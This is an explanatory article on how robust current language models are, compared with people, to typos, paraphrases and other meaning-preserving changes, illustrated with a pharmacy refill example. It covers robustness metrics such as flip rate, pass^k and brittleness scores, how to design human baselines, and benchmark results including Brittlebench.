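# How robust current language models are compared with human language users on real tasks

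## What it means for a language user to be robust

Robustness is how well a language user's performance holds up when an input changes in a way that should not matter to the task. Most of these changes are ordinary, such as a typo, a different word choice, or a reordered list. People cope with many of them without noticing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of the same reading and answering, and researchers disagree about whether they cope as well.

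Suppose a pharmacy receives the message "hi need refil on my hydroxalazine, the one for itching, out tmrw thx". No drug has that name, but it resembles both hydralazine, which treats high blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching. A robust reader understands "refil" and "tmrw", infers from the itching that the sender means hydroxyzine, and then looks up or asks for missing details, such as the sender's name and the strength of the tablets. Professional records contain similar misspellings. In *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (2026) found "Zorfan" for Zofran and "morphin sulfate" in a database of nursing-home records, and they note that a garbled name can delay treatment while staff work out what it means.

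Without the words "the one for itching", the message does not show which of the two drugs is meant, and the right response is to ask. So robustness cannot mean giving the same answer however the input changes, because some changes alter the task.

Two studies have examined whether language models ask for clarification when they should, and the second also examined people. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models caught well over half of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear questions. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous items. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge,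 Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared models with people on 100 dialogues in which one person directs another to build a structure in the video game Minecraft. The human builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous "this" or "the same thing" referred to. They guessed and fixed mistakes afterwards, and the questions they did ask were mostly about the task itself. The models did roughly the reverse, asking more about ambiguous references and less about the task. Guessing is sensible when a mistake means one misplaced block, but much less so when the question is about blood pressure tablets.

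### Accuracy, consistency and understanding

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, takes its definition of robustness from an international technical specification. It defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Those circumstances could include changes that ought to alter the answer, so a test of robustness in language needs a narrower definition. Such tests usually use meaning-preserving perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input that keep the sense of the request and the correct answer the same. A robustness gap is the difference in robustness between models and people on the same task under comparable conditions.

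One system might handle 90 of 100 clean pharmacy messages correctly, but only 60 of the same messages once they contain typos. Another might handle 70 of the clean messages and 69 of those with typos. The first system is more accurate on clean text but far less robust, and a pharmacy whose customers type on their phones would do better with the second.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message sent twice can get two different replies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency, which concerns repeated runs under identical conditions, from robustness, which concerns what happens when conditions change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. It matters in practice because a model that changes its answer after a paraphrase might also have changed it if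 the original message had been repeated. A system can also be perfectly consistent while always giving the same wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) and found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. They single out consistency and predictability as the weaknesses, not robustness.

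Understanding is harder to define. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) describes three views of it. The first is that understanding is a fixed mapping between words and meanings, to which people have special access. The second is that understanding is only reliable behaviour, so a giant look-up table with a sensible reply to every possible message would qualify. Moore favours the third, that a listener understands when the words reproduce an internal representation close enough to the one the speaker intended. On this view, reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding but may not be enough to establish it, and someone who blurts out the right answer without thinking has not understood the question. Robustness is a property of behaviour, so researchers can measure it without settling what goes on inside the language user, but it cannot prove understanding on its own.

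### Four sources of difficulty

The most familiar kind of noise is accidental, such as typos, wrong homophones and autocorrect errors. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo.

Rewording changes how a request is expressed without introducing errors into the text. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan". A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its answers change with the wording or formatting of the same request.

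Unfamiliar content is a separate problem, because a correctly spelled, plainly worded message may still concern a drug that came onto the market last month. Lu and colleagues met a version of this problem when they trained a small specialised model to spot misspelled drug names, using names from a standard drug vocabulary and artificial typos. On new names from that vocabulary, the model had a 95% chance of rating a randomly chosen misspelled name as more suspect than a correct one. On new names from the nursing-home records, the figure was 79%. The real records had their own conventions and kinds of error, and the model's skill with artificial typos carried over only partly.

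Some inputs are designed to make the reader fail, such as a forged doctor's note or an innocent-looking message that hides an instruction to a chatbot. An attacker can try a thousand changes and keep the one that works, so a failure rate under attack is closer to a worst case, while a failure rate under random noise is closer to an average. NIST deals with adversarial use mainly under security and resilience. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measure, and whether failing under attack is evidence about ordinary robustness is disputed.

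### How a language model gets from text to answer

Expectations about how models would cope with all this come largely from how they work. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A misspelling can change how the text is split. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Training sets those numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "age", whose embedding is close to that of "epoch" and far from that of "coffee".

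At this stage "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money. An operation called attention then adjusts this embedding to fit the context. For each token, the model calculates how relevant the other available tokens are and mixes information from them into that token's embedding in proportion to their relevance. In "She swims toward the bank", the word "swims" shifts the embedding of "bank" towards the river meaning. In the pharmacy message, attention can combine information from the garbled drug name and "itching". The model repeats the operation through many layers, each working on the output of the one before.

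From the result, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far:

P(tₙ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here tₙ is the next token and the others are the tokens already in the text. The system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "To be or not to", the most likely next token should be "be".

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a model acquires these abilities in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a body of text, often trillions of words long. The resulting model completes text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with good responses, and on people's rankings of its answers. The most advanced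 models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. This could help a good deal with a muddled request, since the model can write out both candidate drugs before choosing one. However, the written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what produced the answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that its logical validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right.

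### Two expectations

In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy (2021) build their case on the fact that a model trained only on text has never seen the things it describes, such as a pill. They argue that people connect words to concepts, which perception and action tie to the world. In one of their examples, a woman says she cannot come to a reception "because of Fred", then explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener can infer why she has to stay home from knowing that dogs need to be fed and let out.

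Lake and Murphy list five things that a theory of word meaning has to support: describing a scene, choosing words to serve a goal, following instructions, understanding new combinations such as "apartment dog", and changing one's beliefs when told something. They argue that the text-based models of the time fell short because their word representations relied too much on patterns in text and too little on knowledge of the world. One of their examples is a passage generated by GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in which unicorns have a "distinctive horn" in one sentence and are "four-horned" in the next.

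Lake and Murphy write about the psychology of meaning and barely discuss typos, but it is easy to infer from their argument that text-based models will be fragile. Someone who knows what the tablets are for can recover a garbled name from the situation, while a system that has only the regularities of text needs the garbled version to be close enough to something in its training data. The largest model Lake and Murphy examined was GPT-2, and they decline to predict that any kind of computer model will never manage some task, since they consider the record of such predictions "spotty". They claim that text-based models alone will not amount to a psychological theory of word meaning, which is compatible with those models becoming very good at practical tasks.

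Moore reaches a similar expectation by considering what text leaves out. Writing rarely spells out the physics of a tower of blocks or who was present when someone spoke, so it under-specifies what people mean. By the age of five, an average American child has heard ten to fifty million words, while GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, trained on some 300 billion tokens. The child needs fewer words because it has so much else to learn from. Moore also points out that people assume other speakers share their built-in leanings, but have no grounds to assume this of a machine. A machine's mistakes may therefore surprise its users.

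The opposing view is that enough varied text makes a system robust. Moore calls a strong form of this view the "Scaling Paradigm" and agrees that, in theory, a system with enough data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) should become indistinguishable from a person when tested only through text. Moore doubted this was practical, because extrapolating from one large 2022 model put the price of perfect scores on a set of English tests at about a billion dollars, which seemed infeasible at the time.

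A plausible mechanism supports the optimism. Web text used in training already contains the misspellings, the abbreviations and the many ways of asking for a refill. Because similar expressions get similar embeddings, a slightly odd input may land close to a familiar one, and the model can respond to it in a similar way. Millière and Buckner (2024) cite work suggesting that this sort of blending between similar expressions explains why neural networks often seem more resilient than older systems built from explicit rules. This leaves open how either kind of system compares with people.

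Some results favor the optimists' view. Joshi and colleagues, who had expected otherwise, corrupted health-related texts with typos, homophones and deleted words, often heavily, and gave them to three models. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons, fell by between 5% and 50% in 104, and fell by more than 50% in 15. Deleting words did the most damage, unsurprisingly, since a deletion can remove information the answer depends on. The experiment didn't test people, so it can't show whether models or people are more robust.

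Philosophers have not settled what makes a language user robust. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner reject the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, which they call the "redescription fallacy". They take more seriously the charge that models succeed on cases close to their training data and fail on cases further from it, and they accept that trivial changes to a problem have often made performance collapse. Interpreting such a collapse requires distinguishing performance (what a system does on a given occasion) from competence (the ability it has). A model can succeed because its training data included the test questions, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

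People more readily accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, and experiments have found the same bias in language models. Few would conclude from this bias that people cannot reason. Millière and Buckner regard the evidence so far as mixed, and want to settle the dispute with controlled experiments that use new material and with studies of models' internal workings.

### Which people

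Human language users are a mixed population. Many studies recruit crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and may be hurrying. Others recruit experts, who know the subject and may also know the test format. Neither group represents ordinary speakers, who differ in education, first language, age and patience. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* cites research showing that patients misspell medical terms significantly more often than clinicians, and gives "byopsi" and "methastasis" as examples from an online community. The gap between models and people can grow, shrink or reverse depending on who took the test and how long they had.

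All human language users make mistakes when they write. *Texting Teens in Transition*, a study of text messages between nurses and teenage patients, found typing errors in 5 of the nurses' messages and 11 of the teenagers'. The nurses and teenagers seemed to understand each other without trouble, though the study did not test this.

People also make mistakes when reading, sometimes when the text has no errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices describes a pharmacy that received a printed prescription for hydroxyzine and filled it with hydralazine. The patient, a 21-year-old man, went to an emergency department with headaches, numbness and difficulty breathing. He told staff he had started a new medicine for anxiety and insomnia, and showed them the bottle. The physician suspected a mix-up and called the pharmacy, which confirmed it.

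## How robustness is measured

Suppose a pharmacy wants to know whether a language model would handle badly written refill requests as well as its staff do. It collects 100 real messages and writes three more versions of each with the same meaning: one with typos, one paraphrased, and one with the details in a different order. The pharmacy gives every version once to each of two systems, A and B, and counts the correct replies.

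| Version of the 100 messages | System A correct | System B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 60 |
| Typos | 88 | 52 |
| Paraphrase | 96 | 59 |
| Details reordered | 94 | 57 |

System A is more accurate on every version, but whether it is more robust depends on the measure. In the formulas below, a₀ is a system's accuracy on the original messages and aⱼ is its accuracy on version j. The values in the last two rows depend on which messages a system got wrong as well as how many, so they are also assumed for this example.

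| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop (typos) | a₀ − aⱼ | 10 points | 8 points |
| Relative drop (typos) | (a₀ − aⱼ) / a₀ | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| Worst-case accuracy, by version | lowest aⱼ | 88% | 52% |
| Spread across versions | standard deviation of the aⱼ | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Worst-case accuracy, by message | messages right in every version / all messages | 80% | 35% |
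| Flip rate (original to typos) | messages whose result changes / all messages | 12% | 32% |

### Drops, worst cases and flips

The absolute drop is the number of extra messages per hundred that go wrong when customers make typos, and by this measure B is more robust. The relative drop is the share of its original successes that a system loses, and by this measure A is more robust, because B had only 60 correct answers to begin with and its losses are a larger share of them. A system that already gets everything wrong has an absolute drop of zero. B is again more robust if we compare the growth in errors, since typos multiply A's errors by six (from 2 to 12) and B's by only 1.2 (from 40 to 48).

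All of these measures are legitimate, and a pharmacy planning how many mistakes its staff will have to fix should probably look at the absolute drop. But reporting only one kind of drop can mislead when the people and models being compared start from different accuracies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends that benchmarks routinely report relative drops. Publishing the two accuracies behind each drop is better still, because readers can then calculate the other measures.

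Worst-case accuracy can mean the lowest score on any one version or the share of messages a system gets right in every version. For A, these figures are 88% and 80%. The second is lower because different versions cause errors on different messages. Adding versions can lower either figure but never raise it, so a worst case over four wordings is not comparable with one over forty. Chance also lowers the minimum score. If a system had a 94% chance of getting each message right regardless of wording, and the pharmacy tested ten wordings of its 100 messages, the lowest of the ten scores would typically be about 90%.

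*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises earlier research in which even strong models did much worse with the worst wording of a prompt, and it was often hard to predict which wording that would be.

The spread across versions shows how much a score depends on the tester's choice of wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) measures this spread as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompt templates. But many individual results can change even when average accuracy changes little. When typos appear, B's accuracy falls by only 8 points, but 32 of its results change, 20 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The flip rate measures how often such changes occur. Some researchers count only changes in correctness, as here, while others count any change of answer, including a change from one wrong drug to another.

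A system with a 98% chance of being right on each attempt will switch between right and wrong on about 3.9% of messages (2 × 0.98 × 0.02) even when it receives the same text twice. Testers measuring a flip rate therefore need a control in which they repeat the original message unchanged.

### From one prompt to many

For years, most benchmarks used a single instruction template per task, a fixed wording with a slot for each test item. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues showed how misleading this could be. They had a model paraphrase the instructions, usually well over a hundred times per task, and checked the paraphrases by hand. They then ran 20 models on 39 tasks, using these paraphrases for most tasks and human-written ones for the rest.

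Small changes in wording had large effects. The model Falcon-7B scored 81% when asked to write a word that does not "contain" a certain letter, and 19% when "have" replaced "contain". On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. In 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, at least one pair of wordings produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

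These models are now old and most were small, so their scores are only of historical interest. The objection to single-prompt scores still applies because it concerns the method. A score from one wording reflects both the model's ability and how well that wording happens to suit the model, and one score isn't enough to separate the two.

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed different summaries for different users:

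MaxP = the highest accuracy over all wordings

AvgP = the mean accuracy over all wordings

CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

MaxP suits a developer who can pick the best template and keep it, while AvgP suits someone who cannot control the wording, such as a pharmacy whose customers write as they please. CPS, the combined performance score, rises with MaxP and falls as the gap between MaxP and AvgP grows. For A, MaxP is 98%, AvgP is 94% and CPS is about 94%. For B, the figures are 60%, 57% and 58%.

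*State of What Art?* varied the instructions but not the test items. A successor, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), also perturbed the questions themselves, with typos, paraphrases, added context and stray punctuation. Its models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

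They also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variation between items, which is large when some items are consistently hard and others consistently easy. V_prompt is the average variation between versions of the same item. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by Var(Y), which gives the share of the total variation that arises within items.

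A high brittleness score can mean that a model has few consistent failures left. Suppose A makes its 24 errors on 20 messages, getting 16 of them wrong in one of the four versions and four wrong in two. Then V_prompt is 0.040, Var(Y) is 0.056, and A's brittleness score is 71%. Suppose B gets 14 messages wrong in one version, 19 in two, 8 in three and 24 in all four. B's score is 36%, even though wording changes its results on 41 messages, compared with 20 for A. B's score is lower because it always gets many messages wrong, which makes V_item large, while A has no such messages. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the high scores of some benchmarks that many models have nearly mastered. Because they ran each prompt only once, their V_prompt also includes random variation, so they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

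### Repeated attempts

Running each prompt several times makes it possible to measure the random variation directly. Suppose a system makes n attempts at an item and c of them are correct. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the standard estimates are:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

family pass^k = the product of pass^k over all variants of the item

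Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all of them are. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the pass@k formula averages over every possible set of k attempts from the n recorded. The pass^k formula does the same. If a system gets a message right in five of six attempts, its pass@1 is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts exclude the failed one.

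Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on several pieces of generated code. Pass^k is more relevant to a pharmacy that sends the first reply to the customer, because nothing filters out bad replies. The choice of metric can change which model looks best. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 94%, but a pass^20 of only 18%.

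Now suppose that A has a 98% chance of being right on every attempt, whatever the message or wording, and that its errors are independent. Family pass^4 with four variants requires four correct attempts at each variant, or 16 in total. A will get all 16 right only about 72% of the time, since 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72. Its score would be much higher if it always failed on the same 2% of messages and always succeeded on the rest.

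| Measure | Independent errors | Errors always on the same messages |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 98% | 98% |
| pass@4 | almost 100% | 98% |
| pass^4 | 92% | 98% |
| family pass^4, four variants | 72% | 98% |

Most real systems fall in between. If A were always right on half of the messages and had a 96% chance of being right on each attempt at the other half, its average would still be 98%, and it would get all 16 attempts right 76% of the time.

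*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule. When attempts share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, and the average success rate is p,

pass^k ≥ pᵏ and pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

with equality for k of two or more only if the hidden condition makes no difference. The distance between the measured pass^k and pᵏ is therefore a quick test for correlated errors. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) checked the assumption of independence on agents and found systematic violations. The difference can be large: the top model that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested on easy questions had a pass@1 of 97.8%, which would imply about 70% for 16 independent attempts, but its family pass^4 was 92.4%. Raising an average score to a power can make a model look much less dependable than it is.

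Pass@k and pass^k on a fixed prompt measure consistency, while family pass^k combines consistency with robustness. Comparing four attempts at the same wording (pass^4) with one attempt at each of four wordings (family pass^1) separates robustness from consistency. Averaged over the four wordings, pass^4 is always at least as high as family pass^1, and the two are equal only if every wording is equally hard for the system, so any difference beyond sampling error is an effect of the wording. That effect shows a lack of robustness only if the variants preserve meaning, and some of the variants in *Humanity's First Exam* have different correct answers.

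### What a human baseline must report

To find out whether its staff are more robust than A, the pharmacy has to test them too. Machine-learning researchers had no agreed way of making such comparisons, so Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) proposed guidelines in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They complain that studies may omit basic facts, such as the number of participants and their expertise.

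*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a newer reporting standard written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but its requirements for human baselines apply more widely, including to tests of robustness. Under the standard, a report should describe the participants and how they were recruited, give their results, explain how their test differed from the model's, and describe how the testers elicited the participants' performance.

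| What to report | Why it matters in the pharmacy test |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and how many | Pharmacists know drug names that most crowd workers do not |
| Pay and motivation | Someone paid per message has a reason to hurry |
| Time allowed and time taken | A rushed reader misses the words "for itching" |
| Instructions and practice | Early mistakes may come from an unfamiliar form |
| Tools | A drug database makes many misspellings easy to resolve |
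| Attention checks and exclusions | Removing careless readers raises the human score |
| Answers per person and per message | Twenty answers could come from twenty people or from two |
| Repeated items | Someone who has seen the clean version can recall it when the misspelled one arrives |

The effects of recruitment and pay on human performance are hard to separate. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), online participants, who received $1.50 each, performed differently from students who came in person and received $10. The researchers had expected the students to do better, partly because the university selects for academic ability, so the difference cannot be attributed to pay alone.

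Researchers disagree about attention checks, which are simple questions meant to catch people who are not reading. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) tested whether people and GPT-3 could track what a character in a story believes. It excluded 513 people for failing a check and kept 613 responses. Most of the failed answers named a place that was neither of the two correct locations, which suggests those people were not paying attention. GPT-3 passed both checks on 86% of the items. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a similar comparison, left out attention checks because some people resent them and fail on purpose, and because excluding those who fail can leave too few young and less educated participants.

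Whether a study should exclude inattentive people depends on what it is meant to measure. Excluding them gives a better estimate of competence, since the way a task is administered can hide what people are able to do, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out. But if a pharmacy wants to know how its staff would perform on a busy afternoon, the results should include lapses of attention. A study that removes careless people but keeps every careless answer from the model compares people's best performance with the model's ordinary performance.

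### Many people once, or one person many times

Both belief-tracking studies gave each person a single test question so that nobody could learn from earlier ones. This matches a model that starts afresh with every prompt. It also means neither study can show whether the same person would give the same answer again.

Suppose ten members of staff each read a garbled message once, and nine get it right. Each person might have a 90% chance of reading it correctly on any occasion, or nine might always get it right and the tenth never. The probability that a randomly chosen person gets it right four times running is 66% in the first case (0.9⁴) and 90% in the second. If the pharmacy instead asked four different people, drawn at random from a large workforce with the same 90% average, all four would be right about 66% of the time in both cases. Agreement among four people is therefore a poor substitute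 for one person's pass^4, and will often make people look less consistent than they are.

This limits what many published baselines can show. Kelly and colleagues had four people each answer a question once, and only in its original version. They acknowledge that they therefore have no human family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores.

Researchers who label texts by hand have long distinguished agreement between coders from a coder's agreement with his or her own earlier work. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Barrie and colleagues that applies this distinction to models. It measures how stable a model's answers are when the prompt stays the same and across prompts with similar meanings. The pharmacy could do the same with its staff by showing each person some messages twice unchanged and others first clean and then with typos. If results changed more often for the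 messages with added typos, the typos would be the likely cause. People remember messages they have seen, while a model in a new session normally does not, so the pharmacy would have to wait days or weeks before the second showing and report the length of the gap.

### Why small samples inflate divergence

Some tasks have no single right answer. If the pharmacy asks readers whether a message sounds urgent, it can still test whether typos change the replies, by comparing the whole distribution of answers before and after. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, with M halfway between them,

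JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives an intuitive reading. Someone picks P or Q by the toss of a coin and shows you one answer drawn from it. The divergence is how much that answer reduces your uncertainty about which distribution it came from, on average. It runs from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they have no answers in common.

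If 90% of replies to the clean message are "urgent" and 70% of replies to the misspelled one are, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is about 0.047 bits. A single answer is weak evidence of which message the reader saw, but the evidence accumulates over many answers. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of answers sufficient to tell two distributions apart grows in proportion to 1/JSD for a classifier that weighs all the evidence together, and with the square of 1/JSD for a classifier that takes a majority vote over separate guesses.

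The measure can be far too high when samples are small. If typos make no difference and readers say "urgent" half of the time for either version, a pharmacy that collects one answer to each version will get different answers half of the time. The calculated divergence is one bit when the answers differ and zero when they match, so it averages 0.5 bits even though the true value is zero.

Larger samples shrink the error without removing it. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates a classical result: with r possible answers and a sample of n, the calculated entropy falls short of the true value by about (r − 1)/2n nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Two samples of n from the same distribution make a combined sample of 2n, whose entropy falls short by only half as much. Putting these into the formula for the divergence leaves a false divergence of about

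(r − 1) / 4n nats

With two possible answers and ten readers per version, this is about 0.036 bits, nearly as large as the real shift in the example. With five possible answers, it is about 0.14 bits for samples of ten and 0.014 bits for samples of a hundred. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so the figures for ten are rough.

Human answers cost more to collect than model answers, so human samples are usually smaller, which inflates their measured divergence more. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, collected ten human answers per item for each wording and 100 from each model, and warn that this may have raised the human figures. One remedy is to calculate the models' divergence from random sets of ten answers, to match the human sample size. Another is to give the original wording to a second group of people, which shows how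 far two groups differ when the wording is the same.

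## Tests that disturb the input and measure only the model

The most common way to test robustness is to take an existing benchmark, disturb its questions, run a model on both versions and compare the scores. It is also the cheapest, because researchers do not have to recruit or pay participants. A single study can therefore cover dozens of models or more than a hundred thousand answers.

### How a typo reaches the model

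Suppose a model's vocabulary contains "refill" but not "refil". The correct spelling is a single token, whose embedding reflects the many sentences about refills in the training data. The misspelling is split into fragments, perhaps "ref" and "il", and the embedding of each fragment reflects all the unrelated words that contain it. Where a person sees one missing letter, the model's later layers have to construct something close to "refill" from the fragments and the surrounding words.

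Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a paper about a software library for altering text, says typos can affect a model by splitting familiar words into rare fragments. Answers can change for other reasons too. In some of Tran's examples, swapping two easily confused words changed a model's answer even though the number of tokens stayed the same.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked how disturbed input affected four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models, using 300 Wikipedia passages. In one condition they replaced 5% of characters with a neighbouring key, which would alter nearly a quarter of five-letter words. The smallest GPT-2's uncertainty about each next token rose from the equivalent of choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens to about 370. Replacing 5% of words with synonyms raised it only to about 67. Some of the rise under typos is unavoidable,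 since misspelled text is harder for anyone to predict. But GPT-2's continuations also changed much more with typos than with synonyms (an edit distance of 0.51 against 0.13, where 0 means identical).

Typos and random character changes altered the activity in the model's layers the most, while shuffling the tokens in one stretch of the passage left it fairly similar to the activity for clean text. This comparison is rough because a typo can change the number of tokens, and the measure then compares the activity for different words.

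Attention runs through many parallel units called heads. Some are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and attend to whatever followed it. The more strongly a GPT-2 head behaved like this, the more its attention tended to spread out when Chan and colleagues disturbed the text. They also ran the model on disturbed text with one head's output replaced by its output from the clean run, to see how much normal behaviour returned. Heads that copy the tokens they attend to tended to restore the most. This experiment requires the number of tokens to stay the same, so it covered replaced and shuffled tokens but not typos. Chan and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal mechanism. Their main conclusion is that no single measure captures the damage. When they replaced half of the text, random tokens and random words changed GPT-2's output by about the same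 amount, but random tokens made the model far more uncertain.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Misspelled text activated extra features, most of them spurious, which suggests that typos put the model into states unlike those that occurred in training.

### From broken translators to general-purpose models

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2018) is the usual starting point for this research. It showed that translation systems of the time did badly on text with artificial errors, such as shuffled letters, and on text with the kinds of mistakes people make. Chan and colleagues cite it as evidence that noise can substantially harm a system's performance while the text stays easy for people to interpret. Many later studies assume that contrast.

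Models have improved a good deal since then. In *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text*, Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024) added varying amounts of noise to several datasets and found that generative models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, coped quite well. Earlier models such as BERT and RoBERTa had been sensitive to the same sort of noise. The generative models can often repair bad text too, and with a little prompting they set a new record on a test of correcting grammatical errors.

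Larger models also seem more robust. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), putting typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of decisions for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% for one with 9 billion, although these models differ in more than size.

Models have improved, but typos still lower their scores. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, scored 82.1% on a broad test of knowledge and language. Its score fell to 74.9% when 5% of the words had a one-letter typo and to 68.8% when 75% did, so more than half of the loss had already occurred at 5%.

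### Brittlebench

The broadest test of fairly recent models is *Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in October. Their main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. They made four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes include typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words that run together or split apart.
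- Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.
- Added context includes a persona, an emotional plea or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

The table shows each model's average accuracy on the original questions, then how many percentage points it drops under typos and under the most damaging change in each group.

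| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Worst word-level change | Worst padding | Worst added context | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
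| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most points when the prompt contained runs of extra spaces, followed by missing function words (4.6 points) and typos. Padding the prompt with spaces raised its score by 1.5 points. Typos lowered GPT-5's score by more than twice as much as Claude's, but GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might well have done better with more. The 95% intervals for the worst word-level change are about 4 to 10 points for Claude and 4 to 17 for GPT-5, so they are too wide to say with confidence which model is more robust.

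The study's headline figure, a fall of about 21%, matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. The model's accuracy fell to 22%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Paraphrases did little harm to most of the models. Romanou and colleagues point out that this may overstate their robustness, because a paraphrase by another language model could standardise the wording and make a question easier.

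The test also used far more typos than ordinary writing contains. The default setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, whereas Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 14% of health searches contain any. Claude's 4.3-point drop is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to a forecast of how it would handle a typical customer's message.

The ranking of the six open-weight models shifted far more under some changes than under others. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with line breaks or quotation marks. By the study's variance measure, differences between versions of the same question account for about half of the variation in most open-weight models' results and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Phrasing accounts for at most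 these shares.

Combining two changes usually made performance worse. For Qwen3 8B on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, some pairs of changes cut accuracy by about 45%.

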